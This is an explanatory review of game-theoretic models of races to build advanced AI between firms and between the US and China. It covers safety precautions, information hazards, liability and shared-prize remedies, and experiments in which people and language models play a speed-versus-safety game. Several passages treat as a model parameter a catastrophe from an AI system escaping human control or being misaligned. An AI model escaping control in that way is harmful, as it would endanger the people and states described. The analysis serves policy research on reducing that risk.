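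In every case, though, the teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak can't assume that its carelessness will never matter. Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. The dangerous information here is who is ahead, so the result is no argument against publishing safety methods. It does complicate arms control, because inspectors who check that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn how advanced its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

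The zeros in the table also depend on the generous assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a fixed disadvantage in the race. Under that assumption, the risk falls to zero once the pressure to race is low enough. No known precautions could guarantee complete safety for a real AI system.

### Fewer teams and less enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, since adding teams raises the risk under both no information and public information. Under private information, however, adding teams lowers the risk when ability matters a lot. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the private-information risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. The same change raises the public-information risk from 12 to 27 percent, because the best two of five teams are likely to be close in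 ability.

Merging is a more natural remedy for companies than for great powers, which would have to reduce enmity instead. Armstrong and colleagues mention building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues study a more specific remedy, the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal that AI developers promise to give away much of any enormous profits they make. If the winner has to share the prize, losing is less bad for the others.

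In the first row of the table with public information, the risk is 42 percent and the enmity is 1. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes that they value 60 percent as much as winning, Bova and colleagues' formulas reduce the risk to 28 percent and the effective enmity to 0.625. Each firm's expected payoff, before it learns which of them is ahead, rises from 0.29 to 0.40. The pledge works only if it is enforced, however, and Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Two governments would have no court above them to enforce a pledge.

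### What the model leaves out

Safety in the 2013 model consists only of precautions, which always slow a team down. No team does safety research that others could use, so nobody can free ride on it. We can still work out what such research would do. If a shared method halved the score a team gives up for total safety, from one point to half a point, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*. In the first row of the table, that would cut the public-information risk from 42 to 23 percent. But the model doesn't cover whether any team would put resources into developing the method.

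The losers' precautions don't matter either, because only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in one version of their model, in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state still bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions, but its rival gets part of the benefit if the rival wins, so both states take less care. If we give the two equal weight and otherwise keep the first row's assumptions, with no information, each state's safety falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk rises from zero to one half. This combines free riding with racing, although the states share the benefit of precautions rather than research findings.

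The model also limits what teams can prefer. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, which excludes teams that hate a rival enough to prefer a disaster to its victory. Low enmity can represent a team that thinks disaster is far worse than losing. But the model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds the AI, so it cannot represent a team that would rather have no AI than a dangerous one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), states instead choose between racing and safety, and catastrophe has its own payoff, which can be worse than the payoff for losing.

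Each team also chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin* that the model is static, so a team cannot see a rival slow down and slow down in response.

### Races that depend partly on luck

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that allows for luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

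e^(*mk*₁)/[e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)]

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 20. The 2013 model is the limit as *m* grows without bound.

Luck makes a close race less dangerous. Under the 2013 rule, two states that know their capabilities are exactly equal take no safety precautions, because the slightest cut in safety would win the race. Under the new rule, a small cut raises a state's chance of winning only slightly, and equilibrium safety is 2 divided by the product of *m* and enmity. With enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.11 when *m* is 20 and 0.37 when *m* is 6, and both states take every precaution when *m* is 2.

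Luck also has a drawback, because it lets a careless laggard win more often. Under public information, the extra care that luck encourages outweighs this drawback, since each state can see how little it would gain by cutting corners. Under private information, states increase their care more slowly as decisiveness falls. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the order reverses at *m* = 6. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

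This substantially corrects the idea that transparency is dangerous. In that example, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under either kind of information, so public information would do no noticeable extra harm even in the extreme case. With a larger *μ*, it could still do considerable extra harm, as the third row of the table shows.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1958, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that belief. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. In the space race, new information had the opposite effect. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the American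 government, which had not made speed a priority, that it had a close rival. The United States sped up and launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't test it. They are also better evidence about speed than about safety, since a state can build missiles quickly without building them carelessly.

A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States then drastically increased its spending. If AI follows the same course, openness about who is ahead would do the most good early and become riskier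 once everyone could see what remained to be done.

### Why more firms mean more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

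An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the industry devotes 100 units to speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of them. If two firms have 50 units each, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 50 to about 50.5 percent, a proportional gain of about 1 percent. If ten firms have 10 units each, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 10 to about 10.9 percent, a proportional gain of about 9 percent. To get that unit, a firm gives up some safety in its own system, which makes winning less valuable. It will accept a larger loss in that value when the proportional gain is larger, as it is with more firms. A single firm with all the resources is already certain to win, so it cannot improve its chance by giving up safety.

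*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a second reason. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as the number of developers grows. If the total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of developers, this makes each one race harder as others enter. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger, each may put less into research as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

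### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. In larger markets, competition reduces safety so much that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

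Suppose that successful AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The expected payoff is then −20 for the winner (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200) and −80 for a firm that stays out while its rivals race. Each firm therefore wants to be the winner, although all of them would be better off, at zero, if nobody built AGI. The 2013 model cannot produce this result because its lowest possible payoff is zero.

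An agreement to stop would still be fragile. If most firms left, the number remaining could fall below the critical size, and building AGI would be worthwhile again because those firms would devote more of their resources to safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in one firm credibly committing to go slower and invest more in safety. In their model, its competitors respond by slowing down too, which can leave all the firms better off.

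The critical size also affects whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can then increase both safety and speed, but above the critical size the effect on risk reverses. A government that restricts its developers' computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. It could also try to reduce the number of developers at home, but it cannot do so in a rival state.

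## Models of a US–China race in which both sides share the catastrophe

In a race between states, fear of the outcome may be the only thing that restrains both sides. An AI system that escaped human control could ruin both the United States and China, so it seems natural to expect that the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe would make both stop.

Recent models differ on whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would lead states to hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that a larger shared cost makes joint restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects the decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* concludes that a large enough cost would lead each state to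 pause out of self-interest. These results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about what each state expects its rival to do and whether its own restraint makes the world safer.

### When the rival might hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, model two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first, which is worth *A*, and coming second is worth *B*. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

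A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that improvement exceeds the cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Each country gets 6 if both stay on the baseline, and accelerating alone gains a country 2 before subtracting the cost *c*. With a cost of 1, a lone accelerator gets 7, so each country is tempted to cheat. With a cost of 3, it gets 5, so neither is tempted. A cost above 2 is therefore enough to remove the temptation, even though the first-mover edge, *A* − *B*, is 8. Abraham and colleagues sometimes describe their condition less precisely, as a comparison between the risk and that edge.

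Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the loss from catastrophe, *c*, is. Once one country accelerates, both lose *c* whatever the other does. In the example, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 6 − *c* if it accelerates too and 4 − *c* if it doesn't. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep two countries from starting a race, but once both are racing, it gives neither a reason to stop on its own.

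A repeated version of the model relies on the threat of permanent retaliation, and the game ends when AGI arrives. If racing and restraint give equal payoffs until then, restraint is stable under the RAND formulas when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With one round a year, the *c* needed in the example falls from 2 to 0.2 if that chance is 10 percent, and to 1 if it is 50 percent. It falls because a cheat gets only one year's head start, while the extra danger lasts until AGI arrives. The threat works only if each country can detect cheating within the year, and it works less well as AGI gets closer.

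Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Repeated play makes the competition worse in this model, as do destabilising new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

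### When the rival is sure to race

Tan's model begins later, with the race already under way. Each side must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other side deploy it. AGI is worth *V* to the winner and costs *I* to deploy. It is aligned with probability *π*, and if it isn't, each side loses *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
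- following: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, whatever *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a side deploys there even though its expected payoff is negative.

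For example, suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20. Each side then prefers to deploy first if *V* is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 6.25. When *V* is 4, deploying first has an expected payoff of −1.8 and following has −4. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of *V* in which both sides race despite an expected loss.

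Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear stand-off, a state that holds its fire survives, so the prospect of a worse war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the AI race, a state that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system fails. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that states would come to treat the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business".

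The result depends on leaving out the possibility that neither side deploys, which would give both zero, better than −1.8. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, and says that the RAND model describes an earlier stage, when the rivals can still choose to cooperate. In both models, a country ignores *c* once its rival has accelerated.

In Tan's model, the follower also gets no benefit from waiting. The chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, but Tan compares leading and following at the same moment and with the same *π*, so a side that holds back neither delays the dangerous system nor makes it safer.

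### When restraint makes the winner safer

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* drops that last assumption. Each state either races or pauses. If a state that races wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, in which case there is no risk. When two equally capable states both race, the risk is therefore 15 percent. If one of them pauses, the racer wins about 82 percent of the time under the paper's main assumptions, and the total risk falls to about 12 percent.

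The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. These surveys covered advanced AI in general and did not measure how much risk racing adds.

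The model measures the cost of catastrophe, *C*, against a safe victory worth 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption:** both states race, and nothing else is stable.
- **Trust:** the game is a stag hunt, in which either joint racing or a joint pause is stable.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
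- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, and nothing else is stable.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty. The leads can be compared with the 0.15 that a state adds to its effective capability by racing instead of pausing.

| Frontrunner's lead | Its chance of winning if both act alike | Preemption | Intermediate outcome | Safe Harmony |
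|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* below 2.8 | Trust, 2.8 to 4.3 | *C* above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | *C* above 3.6 |

A wider capability gap makes the laggard less willing to pause and the frontrunner more willing. The laggard will probably lose if both pause, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will join, and this threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.8 and then to 3.6 as the gap widens. The frontrunner will probably win anyway, so it becomes readier to pause even if its rival doesn't. Once the frontrunner is certain to pause, the laggard no longer has to trust it, so Safe Harmony begins at a lower level of fear when the gap is wider.

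A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier for both states. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the limits for equally matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. The size of the advantage depends partly on how long a lead lasts, which the later evidence on Chinese models addresses. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the limits to 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but because one of the two states always wins in its formulas, it works like luck in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where luck also made close races less dangerous.

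A "pause" in this model means building superintelligence slowly and with complete safety, which is also milder than the moratorium the paper discusses. If even a careful winner had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage, the limits for equal states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8.

The paper's authors think governments are moving towards the range in which they would benefit from pausing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, that year's Bletchley Park declaration by 28 countries, and new national safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what governments would give up. President Trump revoked another of their examples, the 2023 US executive order on AI, in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they concede that current investment suggests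 the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

### One game that gives all three results

A single game with invented numbers can reproduce all three findings. Suppose a successful AI is a prize worth 1. If both states race or both pause, each can expect half of the prize. If only one races, it gets all of it. A catastrophe destroys the prize and leaves each state with a payoff of −*C*. The risk of catastrophe is zero if both pause, 10 percent if one races and 15 percent if both do. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

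| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.1*C* |
| State races | 0.9 − 0.1*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

The 0.9 is the whole prize multiplied by a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the 0.425 is half the prize multiplied by an 85 percent chance. If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.9 − 0.1*C* exceeds 0.5, so when *C* is below 4. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.425 − 0.15*C* exceeds −0.1*C*, so when *C* is below 8.5. This gives three ranges:

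- Below 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 4 and 8.5, each state wants to do what the other does. This is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.5, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

In the stag hunt, the worse the catastrophe, the less a state must trust its rival before it will pause. If *C* is 5, the state must be at least 64 percent sure that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 38 percent if *C* is 6 and to 6 percent if *C* is 8.

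Now suppose the risk is 10 percent whether one state races or both do. The payoff for joint racing becomes 0.45 − 0.1*C*, which is 0.45 better than pausing against a racing rival at every value of *C*. There is then no upper threshold so, as Tan found, no catastrophe is bad enough to make a state stop while its rival races. The lower threshold is still 4, as in the RAND model, so when *C* is above 4, a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause as well.

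Even in this version, the size of the catastrophe, *C*, affects the choice of a state that is unsure whether its rival will race. The trust it needs in order to hold back falls from 82 percent when *C* is 5 to 22 percent when *C* is 20. *C* becomes irrelevant only if the state is certain that its rival will race.

The upper threshold is very sensitive to how much danger a second racer adds:

| Risk if both race (10% if only one does) | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
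|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 44.5 |
| 15% | 8.5 |
| 19% | 4.5 |

In the last row, each racer's system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. Much therefore depends on whether a state's own restraint lowers the total risk. Restraint hardly lowers it if the rival would build an equally dangerous system on the same date anyway. It helps more if every additional system is a separate danger, or if pressure from a close competitor makes the leader careless, as in the 2013 model.

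A state that pauses could also lower the risk by sharing safety research with the racer, but this would make racing alone more attractive. If the research cut a lone racer's risk from 10 to 8 percent, the upper threshold would fall from 8.5 to about 6.1, because a state would do more good by pausing while its rival races. The lower threshold would rise from 4 to 5.25, because a state would also be safer racing while its rival pauses.

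The thresholds also depend on how likely each government thinks the catastrophe is. If the risks were 1 and 1.5 percent instead of 10 and 15, the thresholds would be 49 and 98.5. Two governments could agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and still race because they think it unlikely.

### Liability, shared prizes and smaller disasters

To deter deployment, Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the side that deploys an unsafe system, so that it doesn't cancel out as the shared losses from a catastrophe do. The deployer would post the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. Tan sets the amount at 2*D*, because a planner acting for both sides would count both sides' losses. In the earlier example, the liability is 40, which would raise the value at which a side deploys from 1.25 to 11.25.

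Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller sums could still discourage deployers from risking survivable disasters. His scheme would also need less money than his formula implies. The formula assumes that a deployer pays only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, but under the scheme a deployer would forfeit the money for releasing AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. If the chance of misalignment is 20 percent, losing 8 for certain deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 40.

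Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of 44 percent would also raise the deployment threshold to 11.25. At 50 percent, neither side would gain anything by being first. Such a treaty would resemble the Windfall Clause and would be just as hard to enforce between governments. The liability has a similar problem, because a state might forfeit its deposit in exchange for lasting supremacy.

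Inspections could support both remedies, and a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take more care. But near the end of a race, a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy might release an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

Contrary to many people's hopes, Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not frighten governments into cooperating unless it led them to adopt measures such as liability or prize sharing. Such a disaster might convince both sides that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* has no effect on who wants to deploy first.

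A shared catastrophe could even speed up the race if each side believes its own systems are safer. If a state in the example puts its own chance of alignment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, it expects that deploying first would cut the risk of losing 20 by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this benefit, worth 2, the "saviour premium". Deployment costs 1, so the state would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from deploying a riskier one. A larger *D* would strengthen that motive.

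The prediction is too strong even in Tan's own model. After a disaster, both sides would probably also learn that their systems are less reliable than they had believed. If *π* fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for both, the deployment threshold would double from 1.25 to 2.5, because each side would be less sure of collecting the prize. Abraham and colleagues add that minor accidents might cause a public backlash and stall development. In the worked game, a disaster that raised the perceived cost from 3 to 6 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. That would not end a race by itself, but each side would then do better to keep an agreement if it expected the other to keep it.

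### Is the race a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence already puts states in a stag hunt. They start from the racing advocates' premise that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would then have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. If it could steal the research instead, it might keep pace, and neither state would gain a lead.

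If superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over every army and every other AI system, the state is also more likely to lose control of it, because such an advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in capability that left little time to develop controls. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, perhaps enough to stage a coup. States that care above all about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint.

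Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A lone racer should get 2 and a lone cooperator 0, but their printed table swaps these numbers, which would make cooperation the better choice even against a racer. With the intended payoffs, cooperation is the better choice for a state that sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman therefore think imperfect verification would be enough, but the threshold is this low because they set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 10.

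Katzke and Futerman's paper also contains a strong objection to its own conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America doesn't, and that Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. An American government that cared only about survival would build it. Verification could reverse that decision by reducing the chance that China builds it to below 10 percent, and they expect the huge data centres involved to be hard to hide.

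Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that detection would be enough. He argued in 2024 that a state a few months behind might never catch up, which makes it too easy to break out of an agreement. Inspectors who discovered cheating months later would be too late. Governments may also want more than survival. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying in July 2026 that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". A leader who believes this will value racing alone at much more than 2.

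A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, states the condition more simply. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A lone builder either gains the value of winning or suffers the catastrophe. The game becomes a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe exceeds

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to offset the expected gain from winning. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough. The 10 percent figure matches the lower threshold in the worked game. When *C* is 4, a safe victory is 0.5 better than a joint pause and a catastrophe is 4.5 worse, nine times as much.

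The essay replies to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety arguments, who holds that mutual deterrence cannot work for AGI. Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI is the same as using it. A state that refrained from building it would have nothing to strike back with, so Ash thinks the chance of doom would have to be well above 50 percent to prevent a race. The essay answers that the threshold is 50 percent only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. This does not resolve Ash's worry about a secret project, because in the essay's model too, a state that believes its rival is building AGI prefers to build it as well, unless catastrophe is certain.

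Aschenbrenner raises a harder objection, arguing that governments that believed AGI was powerful enough to be dangerous would also see that economic and military supremacy was at stake. In the essay's formula, doubling both the value of winning and the harm from catastrophe does not change the threshold. Warnings about superintelligence therefore encourage restraint only if they raise the fear of losing control more than the hope of winning. Katzke and Futerman think the danger grows faster, because the conditions required for a decisive advantage are also the ones that make control hardest. Neither side has measured how officials weigh the danger against the advantage.

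Babic and Wong (2026) also call the AI race a stag hunt, but their reason is that countries can gain more by cooperating on policy, governance and trade than by competing. That could be true without any risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't show that a state would turn down a decisive lead.

The fact that two countries are racing does not show which game they are in, because joint racing is an equilibrium in both. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that reward racing. She compares AI developers to rival cities, each hurrying to be the first to drag a wooden horse through its own gates without knowing whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers.

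The two countries may also not be racing for the same thing. A reader of the essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven objected that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. Abraham and colleagues also note evidence that China may be more focused on adoption. Learning this could be enough to make the United States stop in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would not slow the United States down, because racing while the rival holds back gives it the best outcome.

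## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race game

In the models so far, each side weighs its payoffs and chooses accordingly. Experiments can test how people choose when they have to trade off speed against safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simple race game online. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then had AI language models play the same game.

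### The rules of the game

Two players each run a company in a technology race. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. The choices also earn points, and the table shows how many a player gets per round.

| | Rival: Safe | Rival: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player: Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player: Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

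Choosing Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20 percent chance that the race ends, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The average race has nine rounds. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two share the prize if they are tied.

A setback can happen only after the race ends, and only to a company that won or tied. It wipes out everything the company earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set. If the maximum is 60 percent, a company that chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20 percent chance of losing everything. The loser of the race keeps its points from the rounds.

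The next table gives a player's expected total in an average race if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Two players who always choose Safe each get half the prize and nine points from the rounds, or 59 in total. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns more in every round, which brings the points from the rounds to 18 and the total to 68. But with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each has only a 40 percent chance of keeping those points, so the expected total is 27.2, lower than if both had always chosen Safe.

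If players had to choose one option and keep to it, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for maximum risks between about 13 and 51 percent. The experiment used risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, which are all outside that range. At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent the game is a stag hunt. When the risk is 60 percent, a player should choose Safe if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will too. When the risk is 90 percent, it needs to be only 3 percent sure.

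Players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, so a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. A rival who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that rival has less than a 7 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 103 points.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis, 44 percent of them South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

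From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although the higher risk cuts the value of joint Unsafe play by three quarters and Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. The experimenters added the 10 percent condition later. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is only just statistically significant, and not significant in an analysis that allows for players in the same pair influencing each other.

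The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The link was weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that analysis, the link fell just short of statistical significance for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into Unsafe play early.

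The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players take more risk, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step it was behind. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead tended to be more likely to choose it again, perhaps because Unsafe moves are what put a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

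Cautious participants played Unsafe about as often as bold ones. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the average rate of Unsafe play was between 49 and 62 percent in all six groups, whichever gamble they had picked.

### Other races in the laboratory

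An older line of experiments studies patent races, in which players pay for research until one of them reaches a target. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) chose which players started ahead, so their results don't depend on how players came to lead or trail. Players made the most effort when they were level, less when they led and least when they trailed. This fits the 2013 model's prediction that close races are the most dangerous, although effort is not the same as risk. Zizzo's earlier *Racing with Uncertainty* found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

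Trailing players did not put in more effort than leaders in either experiment, likely because a follower in a patent race has to pay for research that will probably be wasted. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, by contrast, an Unsafe move earns points at once, and a player who ends up losing never faces the setback. Falling behind may therefore encourage risk when cutting corners has little downside, and discourage effort when catching up is expensive. A state that trails in AI faces both conditions, because skipping tests saves money and matching a rival's computing power costs a great deal.

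Kassab and Xie also let knowledge spill over. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra step, and players invested more after rounds in which this happened. But a player who invested nothing received nothing, so nobody could free ride.

Their review of earlier work describes a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish, which fits the RAND model of repeated play.

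### How AI models played

Pham and colleagues ran the two-player game with seven language models, most of them small and cheap to run. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
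| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

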